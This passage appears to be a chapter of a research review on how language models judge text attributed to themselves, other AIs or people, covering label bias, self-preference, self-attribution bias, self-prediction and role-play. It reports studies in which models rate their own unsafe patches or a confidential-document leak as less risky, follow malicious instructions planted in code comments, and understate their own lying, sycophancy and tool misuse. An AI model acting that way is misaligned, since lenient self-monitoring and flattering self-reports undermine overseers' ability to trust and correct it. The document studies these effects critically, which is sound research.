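*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), a preprint of an article in *Science Advances*, reports a much smaller effect of an AI label. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as vaccination mandates and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, once with no stated author and nine times with one. The stated author could be "a person", a person from a particular country, an unspecified language model or one of the four models by name.

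Compared with no label, attributing the statements to a language model lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok, and raised it by 0.60 points for o3-mini. The label "a person" also lowered agreement slightly for the first three models and raised it by 0.67 points for o3-mini, so naming any author accounts for much of the change. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news release, quotes Spitale describing "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is a strong description of differences this small.

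Nationality mattered more. The label "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. Germani and Spitale suggest that this was perhaps because the model predicted that such a person would share the Chinese government's views. A good predictor should assign a lower probability to a statement when it conflicts with what its author would normally say. But a reader would not necessarily agree with the statement less, so a model that predicts readers' verdicts need not show this drop in agreement.

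Germani and Spitale tested no people, so their study can't show whether an AI label would lower human readers' agreement by more or less than one point. The one-point drop also isn't directly comparable with the 34-point shift in the literary study. Agreement in their study was usually above 90% and varied little, while a very small preference can decide a forced choice between two similar texts. The literary judges also saw the words "human" and "AI" side by side.

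Ratings also seem to depend on how much of the work a label credits to the AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports how AI reviewers rated papers under different statements about the use of AI. No reviewer's rating changed significantly when the statement mentioned AI help with writing, code or research. Naming an AI as the author lowered every reviewer's rating significantly, and stating that an AI agent had done the research had an intermediate effect. A simple dislike of the word "AI" would not produce this pattern. Human reviewers might well draw the same distinction, but testing that would require a matching experiment with people.

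### Labels that name a particular model

When a label names a model, that model's reputation also affects the judgment. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge blog posts by all three, with no label, the true label or a false one. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. False labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12.

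When the labels were true, Claude appeared to favour itself and Gemini appeared to mark itself down severely. Reputation alone could produce both results. If every judge adds points for "Claude" and subtracts them for "Gemini", Claude will rate its own posts highly and Gemini will rate its own poorly, even if neither connects the name with itself. A predictor that had learned these reputations from public discussion would behave the same way.

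Other results vary with the judge. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), which put the supposed source in the file name, Claude showed the reverse of self-preference, scoring identical texts 0.279 points higher under rival companies' labels, while Gemini scored them 0.175 points lower. A reputation that all judges share can't explain these opposite responses. The companies may have trained their models to talk about competitors in different ways.

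Germani and Spitale call one of their conditions self-attribution, but the prompt only named the model and its country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China". This label lowered agreement in every model except o3-mini. A model that doesn't recognize its own name would treat the label as referring to another model. DeepSeek's label also named China, which had lowered its ratings when given as a human author's country, so its response can't be attributed to treating the text as its own.

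### A label that reads "your own"

Chae and colleagues tested the effect of authorship labels directly. Their ten judges had already scored the selections of story elements without labels. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, each with one of the judge's own selections and one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally. Each judge had made only 30 selections, so some of them must appear in more than one pair. The judge then rated each selection separately under two descriptions, as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model", with three repetitions.

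| Who had made the selection | Average score under "your own selection" | Average score under "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labeling a text as the judge's own raised its score by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, while the text's real source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to text labeled as their own. No model's name appeared, so reputation can't explain the result.

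The self-label raised scores above those the judges had given without labels, and the other label lowered them. Since only one of the labels mentions a language model, a discount for AI work could explain part of the gap, but it can't explain the rise. The judges may be imitating people, who also tend to rate themselves and their work favourably. A model predicting how a person would rate "your own selection" should therefore raise the score somewhat, and without human judges on the same task nobody can say whether 0.4 points is too much. The effect also may not carry over to other tasks, because telling models "you wrote this" has had only a weak effect on how they rate actions.

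### Telling a model that it is a different model

A prompt can also change who the judge is supposed to be. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) did this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* with a word-association task from psychology. The model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a mixed list of good words ("love", "peace") and bad words ("hate", "war"). It writes one of the names after each word. Its score is the share of words where it puts its own name after a good word or the rival's name after a bad one. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

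On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 0.87 and 0.98. When the researchers reached GPT-4o through the developer interface, its score fell to 0.51 against Claude and 0.53 against Gemini. They suspected that the model lacked a hidden instruction, beginning "You are ChatGPT", that ChatGPT's website is thought to supply. So they added a similar instruction that named either the true model or its rival in the task.

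| Model and rival | Score when the prompt gives its true identity | Score when the prompt gives the rival's identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |

One sentence was enough to make GPT-4o give nearly all the good words to Gemini. The exception in the table was a version with words such as "me" and "they", where Gemini didn't clearly adopt ChatGPT's identity and its preference didn't clearly move to GPT either. The effect also appeared with Kingo, an invented rival that the models couldn't have learned anything good or bad about.

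The assigned identity also affected practical advice, though much less. Lehr and colleagues asked models to rate job candidates who praised a particular model, and security software and medical chatbots that ran on one. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to whatever was connected with their assigned identity. Comparing ratings under different names helps separate the effect of identity from the products' reputation with the model. Under the name ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a medical chatbot's safety 0.15 points higher on a seven-point scale if it ran on GPT rather than Gemini. Under the name Gemini, it rated the GPT version 0.55 points lower. The average of the two, a 0.20-point advantage for Gemini, reflects reputation, and changing the name shifted the comparison by 0.70 points.

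A faithful predictor should follow the assigned name, because "You are Gemini" is evidence about who will write the next reply, and people, companies and fictional characters usually speak well of themselves. The near-total reversal in GPT-4o is therefore what we would expect under the simulator view. It is also evidence against a fixed loyalty to GPT, which should have at least partly survived a false name.

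Lehr and colleagues argue against two simpler explanations. To test whether merely mentioning a name makes it more attractive, they used the instruction "You are not ChatGPT", which didn't produce the same preference for GPT and often strengthened the preference for the other model. To test whether the models were playing a role, they added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and Gemini's preference remained. The second control is weak, because a model playing a character can still predict that the character would favour itself after being asked to be fair. A better control would ask the model, under its true name, to predict how Gemini would complete the task. If the prediction matched its own answers under "You are Gemini", the assigned identity would have added nothing to the model's existing predictions about Gemini.

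## Judging the same action in the model's own turn or the user's

A prompt can attribute a text to the model explicitly, with a label such as "your own selection", or implicitly, by placing the text in the assistant's turn. Li and colleagues found that this placement changes next-token predictions in many models. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also changes how a model judges an action, such as an edit to a program or a click on a link. They define self-attribution bias as rating an action as safer or more correct when it is framed as one's own than when it is not.

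### Where the action stands and who produced it

In the baseline, the user presents the action in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it on a ten-point scale. In the previous-turn condition, the action appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it. In the same-turn condition, the user asks for an action and a rating together, and the model gives both in one reply. Khullar and colleagues tested each position with both actions the rater had generated and actions from another source.

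For the previous-turn condition, the researchers saved the model's action and inserted it into the assistant's turn, without any hidden reasoning that led to it. They inserted other models' actions in the same way, so the inputs differ only in the wording of the action.

The researchers tested ten models, the newest from August 2025. In the correctness task, the models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, and then rated them. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common.

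In the security task, the researchers planted requests for unsafe code in comments disguised as notes from the code's maintainers. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked the model to rate the patch's risk or decide whether to approve it.

The researchers also tested computer use. They supplied the action in 200 scripted scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails. In a simulated company, the model read and sent emails itself and could leak confidential documents.

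### Failing patches and risky actions

Here AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one.

| Position of the patch | AUROC, rater's own patches | AUROC, another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| User's message in a new conversation | 0.99 | – |
| Earlier assistant turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 0.99 |

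For the rater's own patches, the share of pairs in the wrong order rises from 1% in the baseline to 8% in the previous-turn condition and 11% in the same-turn condition.

It is unclear which model gave the ratings in each column. Khullar and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater for both in their text, but in their figure caption GPT-5 rates its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the columns compare different raters, and the fall within the first column is better evidence than the difference between the two. The last 0.99 is also puzzling, because Khullar and colleagues write in their methods that they present no same-turn results for other sources' actions.

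AUROC falls because the ratings of failing patches rise more than those of passing patches. Adding one point to every rating would leave AUROC unchanged, since it depends only on the order of the ratings. Passing patches may gain less partly because of the scale's upper limit, since a patch rated 9 can gain only one point.

The effects on risky actions were sometimes large. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak 9 or 10 in the baseline and 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

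### Stated authorship has less effect

Khullar and colleagues also kept insecure patches in the user's message and changed only the stated author. They told the rater that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each rater's average risk ratings typically differed by at most 0.5 points across these three conditions, on a ten-point scale. Raters gave their own patches risk ratings well below that range when the patches appeared in an assistant turn.

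This result is compatible with Chae and colleagues' finding that the label "your own selection" had an effect of about 7% of their scale's range. Half a point is 5% of a ten-point scale. In both studies, stating authorship could have a small effect and position a larger one.

It also makes some sense for a faithful predictor to give more weight to the turn a text appears in than to a user's claim about who wrote it, since turn markers are usually accurate and a user who writes "you wrote this" could be mistaken.

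### Raters and authors in a grid

The researchers then had the models rate one another's work. For each pair of rater and author, they measured how much the rating changed between the baseline and the conditions that put the work in the assistant's turn. The bias was concentrated in the pairs where a model rated its own work, whether the models judged correctness, security or short stories about moral dilemmas. In the correctness ratings, a few shifts exceeded two points and many were 0.3 or less.

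In the grid, other models' patches gained less than the model's own, which counts against the explanation that the wording of the previous-turn prompt simply invited generous ratings. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent only on other models' actions can therefore miss most of the bias. Khullar and colleagues say the bias is fairly easy to avoid by moving the action to a new conversation.

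The grid is hard to interpret because Khullar and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the methods section, they say they insert another model's patch into the assistant's turn, but in the appendix they say they told the rater that a different model had generated the output. If so, this could have cancelled the impression that the rater wrote the patch, and the small shifts for other models' patches wouldn't show that raters respond to the wording of their own patches.

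Some exceptions also weaken the pattern. A few models were more lenient towards other sources' insecure code and stories when these appeared in the assistant's turn. The scripted computer scenarios produced clear shifts even though the rater had chosen none of the actions. In an earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), the average risk rating in 65 dangerous scenarios fell from 82 to 61 on a 100-point scale when the action appeared in a previous assistant turn, and by 15.6 points when the action and rating shared a turn.

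These shifts may overstate the bias because Khullar and colleagues left out cases in which a model either refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one. The model most clearly disowned the action in those cases, so it might also have rated the action severely.

The results for essays on ethical questions are ambiguous. The researchers' table ranks Claude 3.5 Haiku as the most biased model, with a shift of +0.74 points, and Gemma 3 27B as the most self-critical, with −2.42. But the shifts are in ratings of harmfulness, and elsewhere the researchers treat a fall in such ratings as a sign of bias. By that rule, the ranking should be reversed, seven of the ten models show some bias, and the average shift of −0.48 points also indicates bias.

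When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the risk of insecure code, a larger budget for hidden reasoning had no consistent effect on its bias. The bias weakened in some cases, and Khullar and colleagues suggest this is because the inserted conversation then looks less like one the model would have produced. This test covers only one model and one task.

### The self-correction blind spot

An error's position can also affect whether a model corrects it, even when no one asks the model for a rating. Tsui measures this as a self-correction blind spot, the relative loss of accuracy when the same error is in the assistant's turn instead of the user's message. The loss averaged 64.5% across the 14 open-weight models he tested.

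On very simple questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own turn, a blind spot of 57%.

Tsui inserted these errors, so the models had not made them. He also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors they could have caught, since a model may lack the knowledge to correct the rest. But a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck, so some of these successes may not be due to the change of role. Asking the models to try again with the error still in their own earlier turn would show how often they succeed without that change.

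Adding "Wait" after an inserted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the simplest questions, the open models' accuracy rose from 49.9% to 95.7%, higher than the 91.0% they reached when the error was in the user's message. The error was still in the assistant's turn, and in the two models whose internal states Tsui examined, "Wait" hardly moved those states along the direction that separates the roles. A model can therefore correct text in its own turn once a correction becomes a likely continuation. This fits Tsui's finding that ordinary training examples rarely contain corrections.

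Reasoning models, whose training examples contain many corrections, had a small or even negative blind spot. This is compatible with the lack of improvement in Claude Sonnet 4's ratings because the tasks differed. Tsui's models were partway through an answer, while Khullar and colleagues' models were rating a finished action. Learning to write "Wait" in the middle of a solution doesn't necessarily make a model rate finished actions more strictly.

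### Explaining the leniency

Leftover context is one possible cause. When the rater's own patch appears in an earlier turn, the context may also include the request that led to it, with any planted comments that made unsafe code look necessary. If context were the only cause, another model's patch placed after the same request should gain as much, but in the grid it usually didn't.

Selection could still produce part of the pattern in the security task, because the researchers kept problems on which the evaluated model had followed the planted comments. A rater's own patches therefore come from contexts in which it followed the comments, while another model's patches may come from contexts in which the rater would not have. A baseline that pasted the whole earlier conversation into the user's message would test this. The correctness task has no planted comments, so this selection can't explain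 the bias there.

Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. Recognising style can't explain the effect by itself, because the baseline contains the same wording and ratings there depended little on who wrote the patch. The effect would have to depend on both style and whose turn the patch is in. Wang and colleagues found that some models were more likely to claim successful coding attempts as their own than failed ones, and they suggest that such claims partly reflect how a model assigns credit. If the same holds here, models should recognise failing patches least often, yet the ratings of those patches rise most.

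Familiarity could produce the same combination even if the model doesn't know who wrote the text. Ardoin and colleagues found that low perplexity identified a model's own summaries when the prompt was present, but not when it was missing. A patch may likewise be most predictable as a reply to the request that produced it. A rater that favours predictable text would then favour its own patches mainly in the assistant's turn. If this explanation is right, the patches from other models that gain most from being placed in the assistant's turn should be those the rater finds most probable.

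A model may also have learned from human text that people defend what they have done, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. It could then reasonably predict that an assistant will speak well of a patch it has just submitted. But the same prediction would apply equally to another model's patch in the same turn, so the grid counts against this as a full explanation. It fits the computer scenarios better, where supplied actions did gain, because a click contains almost no wording from which a model could infer that someone else had chosen it.

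The action may also serve as evidence. If competent assistants seldom click on phishing links, an assistant's click suggests that the link is safe. But if the assistant was only guessing, this inference is the mistake in Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the two boxes.

Gemma 3 12B seems to make a similar mistake. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final choice. They either left its first answer visible in its earlier turn or replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

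Without advice, the model never changed its answer when that answer was visible, and its confidence exceeded the correct level by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answer was hidden, the excess was 0.001. The model's own guess contained no new information about the city, so its confidence should have been the same in both cases. However, the researchers derived confidence from the probability of the answer token, so a higher value could mean either that the model had become more certain of the latitude or that it was predicting that a speaker would repeat an earlier answer.

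In an easier task about even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its real first answer only 8.8% of the time, so simple copying doesn't explain the result. Hiding the answer removes both the answer and its apparent author, so comparing visible and hidden answers doesn't by itself show that the result depends on the answer being the model's own.

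Khullar and colleagues' central hypothesis is that producing an action commits the model to it, which biases the model's later judgement of that action. But in the previous-turn condition, the model reads a saved copy of the action, so any commitment must come from how it reads the conversation. Commitment is therefore hard to distinguish from learned consistency, unless the hidden reasoning that the researchers removed would have contributed to it.

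## Predicting one's own answers and predicting another's

The tests described so far gave models finished text to predict, identify or judge. Researchers can also ask a model to forecast an answer it hasn't written yet. Any model's next-word probabilities are calibrated on text it samples itself, but a model can still be wrong when asked in one conversation to forecast its answer in another.

### A model against an outsider trained on its answers

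In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed the test that much later work follows. They put a prompt inside a hypothetical question. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The question asks for a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical and just complete the phrase. Other questions asked whether a number would be odd or even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

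Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on datasets it hadn't seen. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

They also trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples. GPT-4o learned to predict Llama 3.1 70B with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted itself with 48.5%. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4%. Since the gap appears both ways, it can't come from one model being generally more capable. The word "you" can't explain it either, because the second model's training questions also used it. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama rose only to 35.2%, levelling off after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had an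 advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. This training included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting its old answers.

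The ability was narrow. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, meaning whether they would change an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted its own behavior on this task with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

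Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism, self-simulation, that fits the successes and most of the failures. In self-simulation, the network computes the answer it would give to the inner prompt, and then a property of that answer, before it writes anything. It may be able to do this for a one-word answer, but not for a film review. Changing the weights would change the simulated answer along with the real one, which would explain why the model's predictions followed its changed behaviour.

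An outsider with a copy of Llama's weights could run the same simulation, so the gap of about 17 points doesn't require the network to treat Llama as special.

### Later tests of privileged access

Researchers say a model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. They disagree about when models have this access.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the gap may reflect differences between the two models. GPT-4o may process text so differently from Llama that it generalises poorly from Llama's answers. Testing in both directions doesn't rule this out, because each model could be bad at imitating the other. A better test would compare Llama with a model that had nearly the same training.

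The models in Binder and colleagues' study also needed special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage without such training. On tasks such as predicting the fifth word of a reply, models predicted their own behaviour better on average than other models did (p = 0.021). But the other models had not been trained on the answers of the model they were predicting, so the result shows only that models predict themselves better than uninformed models predict them.

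Naphade and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 respond to moral dilemmas in three ways: deciding after written reasoning, deciding immediately, or immediately forecasting what it would decide after reasoning. The forecasts came closer to the reasoned decisions than the immediate decisions did. The researchers conclude that the model has access to its later decisions. However, asking the model to forecast its decision may simply make it read the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of Qwen3-32B suggests this, since the forecasting prompt spread the model's attention more widely over the dilemma. Asking the model what another model would decide after reasoning would test whether it matters that the forecast is about itself.

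The evidence on more practical tasks is mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about their own behaviour and each other's, including how that behaviour would change if the prompt were different. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help an observer predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations do, even when those models are stronger. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that only the model has seen, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also showed an advantage.

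A model can also have privileged access without introspecting, in the sense of monitoring its own states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that a model could predict its answer by computing it as usual, without representing its own states as such. Lindsey similarly attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, which doesn't require awareness of how it processes text.

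Even a fact about a model's internal state may be predictable without access to that state. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from examples to predict labels derived from its own internal states. A simple classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, using only the word representations that enter the first layer.

### What would you do, and what would another do?

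A question addressed to "you" tests self-prediction only if the model takes "you" to mean itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) sampled 42,500 continuations from Pythia-410M, a small base model, in tests built around the question "Are you conscious?" Only 62 contained a speaker who claimed to be an AI. Most speakers were human, such as an interviewee answering a reporter. In the newer OLMo models, post-training shifted the ratio of first-person to third-person references to AI by a factor of thirty.

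Several experiments keep a scenario fixed and change little besides the perspective. *ABHBench* (2026) puts a model in the position of an android whose choices include whether to shoot. Models' decisions changed when researchers rewrote the prompts in the third person, keeping the same scenario, dialogue, options and images. But besides changing the pronouns, the researchers asked for an observer's preference instead of a decision.

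*CLASH* (2025) reports that models did significantly worse on high-stakes dilemmas when these were written in the first person. In most settings they also followed the values in the prompt less readily, but a prompt that favoured safety over self-esteem worked better in the first person. The researchers think this is because developers emphasise safety in training. If so, the first person may make a model rely more on what it has learned about how the Assistant behaves. A faithful predictor would also do this when the prompt presents the Assistant as the one choosing.

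First-person framing doesn't always refer to the model. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares "Imagine you are a person who" with "Consider a person who" in questions about emotion. The overall pattern of answers stayed much the same, but when the prompt used the third person, models rated distressing situations as less effortful, less unpleasant and less unfair. Both prompts describe a human, so this difference does not concern how a model treats itself.

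A difference in prompt length can be mistaken for an effect of perspective. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal states and asked whether it detected an injected thought. It reported fewer injections at early layers when a longer prompt asked about "another AI model" than when a short one asked about itself. The researchers first took this as evidence of direct self-access. But when they wrote long prompts about "yourself", the reports fell to about the same level as with the prompt about another model.

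### Stated and measured behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. It covers nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, and nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. Each evaluation measures how often a model does something in different situations, such as how often it abandons a correct answer in each of many academic subjects. The researchers asked models to predict these rates, either for "you" or for "capable AI agents in general", and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

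| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
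| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Showing models the exact questions improved their predictions, but asking about "you" did not. Even with the questions, a model's answers fitted its own behaviour (0.27) barely better than other models' behaviour (0.25). When a model was shown its own record on other situations, it predicted its behaviour less accurately than Claude Sonnet 4 did from the same record. As far as the data can show, frontier models were no better than smaller ones at predicting their individual tendencies.

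Models largely agreed on which academic subjects were hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation on those tests was specific to one model, which left little to know about any individual model. On tests of whether agents followed a policy, the share was as high as 97%, but self-predictions were still poor. However, the models saw only the opening of these long interactions, and the rest would be hard for anyone to predict from that.

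These results are compatible with the advantage Binder and colleagues found. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can teach a network to report a single short answer because the network computes that answer in the pass that produces it, whereas no single pass contains a rate over many situations.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models to predict their own bias towards answering "yes". Training improved the predictions but also changed the models' behaviour. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before training and 0.85 with its current behaviour, so they partly described the model as it was before training. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama-3.3-70B, but their table shows the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.74 for the old behaviour and 0.93 for the new.

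### Better information and flattery

Asking about "you" changed the level of the predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general when given a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact questions. On the test of academic knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. The wording had no effect on a measure where neither direction is better. This pattern looks like self-flattery rather than a general preference for low numbers.

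A model can be correct to predict less lying from itself than from other AIs. Suppose model M lies in 20 of 100 runs and AIs in general lie in 30. M should then predict a 0.2 probability of lying for itself and 0.3 for AIs in general, and so should an outsider that knows M's record. M has better information about itself because it can simulate its own answers. Using that information is compatible with indifference, and it can correct M's forecast upward or downward. If M lies in 40 of 100 runs, it should predict more lying from itself than from others.

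Flattery shifts M's forecast about itself only in M's favour. If M predicts 0.05 for itself when the true rate is 0.2, and an equally informed outsider predicts 0.2, nothing known about M justifies the difference. If M made this shift only when predicting itself, it would breach the criterion that M should predict itself as an informed outsider would.

Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicting their own behavior from a description underestimated their measured rates by an average of 19 points. On an evaluation of misuse under pressure, smaller models always denied that they would misbehave, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave varied answers when asked about those models by name.

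But the two questions also call for different kinds of answer. Models often answered "Would you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while they answered a question about AI agents in general with an estimate of frequency. When models were given only a description of the situation, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents in general.

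An outsider could fully expect M to reply "I would not" when asked whether it would misbehave, and also expect it to misbehave in 20 of 100 runs. The denial is then a poor forecast of M's behaviour, but a faithful predictor of assistants' replies would write the same denial. It shows an unfaithful prediction only if M, when predicting its action rather than its reply, also underestimates the probability that it will misbehave.

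### Games against a supposed copy

In a game, a model has to act on what it expects the other player to do. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a public goods game. In every round, for 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players split it equally.

Each point a player contributes returns 0.8 points to that player, so a player earns the most by keeping everything, whatever the partner does. But if a copy always makes the same choice, a player who contributes C points earns 10 + 0.6C, or 16 points for contributing everything. A player who is told that its partner is a copy can therefore have good reason to cooperate without favouring copies of itself.

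In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The prompt described the partner either as another AI agent or, falsely, as a model with the player's own name. It also told each model to pursue the common good or to maximise its own points, or gave neither instruction. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt used the model's own name.

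| Model | Both pursue the common good, first study | Same, second study | Both selfish, first study | Same, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

One sentence in the paper states that all models gave less in both cases, but the table and conclusion show an increase for selfish models. For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the partner's identity every round and stopped asking for reasoning. Most of the effects shrank, and some changed direction.

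In a third study, four real copies of one model played together. Sonnet 4 with the common-good prompt contributed up to 2.5 points more under its own name, whereas in the first study it had contributed less. Seven of the third study's 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

These reversals show that the models were not simply favouring themselves. The models also may not have understood that the name was theirs. In one game, Sonnet 4 read its own name and reasoned that "this suggests I'm playing against another AI". No condition named a different model, so the effect may come from naming any specific partner.

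*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People typically guess between 22 and 33, while perfectly rational players who expect each other to be perfectly rational would all choose 0. Kim told 28 models that their opponents were humans, other AI models or "AI models like you".

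For 21 of the models, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both other AIs and AIs like themselves. A good predictor should distinguish humans from AIs in this way. Kim also reports that these models guessed 1.15 points lower on average against AIs like themselves than against other AIs, and concludes that they rank themselves as the most rational. Twelve of the 21 already had a median of 0 against other AIs, so their medians couldn't fall any further.

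The selection of models also inflates the average. Kim excluded models that showed the opposite of the claimed pattern, guessing higher against AIs like themselves than against other AIs. With all 28 models included, the average difference in medians falls to about 0.45 points. Even a real difference might not be flattery, since "like you" implies that the opponents probably reason about the game as the model does.

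### All three framings on the same content

No known published experiment uses next-token probabilities on identical content to compare how a model predicts itself, another AI and a person. Kim's game includes all three framings, but each guess reflects both what the model expects its opponents to do and its strategy for beating them. Blandfort and Pawar kept the content fixed, but they compared stated rates and did not include predictions about people.

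A direct test could give a model a dilemma with two options and ask which one it, another named AI or a person would choose. Researchers would record the probability the model assigns to each option under each framing and compare it with how often the model, the other AI and people actually choose that option. Without those frequencies, a difference between the framings would be hard to interpret, because the model, the other AI and people may well choose differently.

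## Words written for a fictional character and words of the assistant

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a speech in which a duke who has poisoned his king claims to be innocent. The reply includes the line "I never touched the king's cup." The model generated this line and it appears in the assistant's turn, so it is the model's own by origin and by role. But the "I" refers to the duke, and the user won't take the line as a statement by the chatbot.

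The line could come from the network, the Assistant or the duke. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability of every word. The user asked one character, the Assistant, for the speech, and another character, the duke, delivers it. The turn markers don't separate the Assistant's words from the duke's, since the same markers enclose the speech and any remark the Assistant adds before or after it. A faithful predictor has to infer from the wording where the duke starts and stops speaking, as it does with dialogue in a novel.

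A developer can also replace the Assistant with another character, using a system message such as "You are a pirate". The pirate then answers the user directly instead of appearing in something the Assistant writes. Most experiments on personas (characters that a prompt tells a model to adopt) work this way, so they provide only indirect evidence about the duke's speech.

### The Assistant as one more character

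*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) treats the Assistant as a character, like the duke. In the chatbot it describes, a hidden prompt introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and a base model continues the dialogue as it would continue a play. If the user asks for a villain, the model writes the villain's lines in the same way. The paper concludes that it is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice of the network behind the characters. On this account, the network has neither the duke's apparent desire for the throne nor the Assistant's apparent desire to help.

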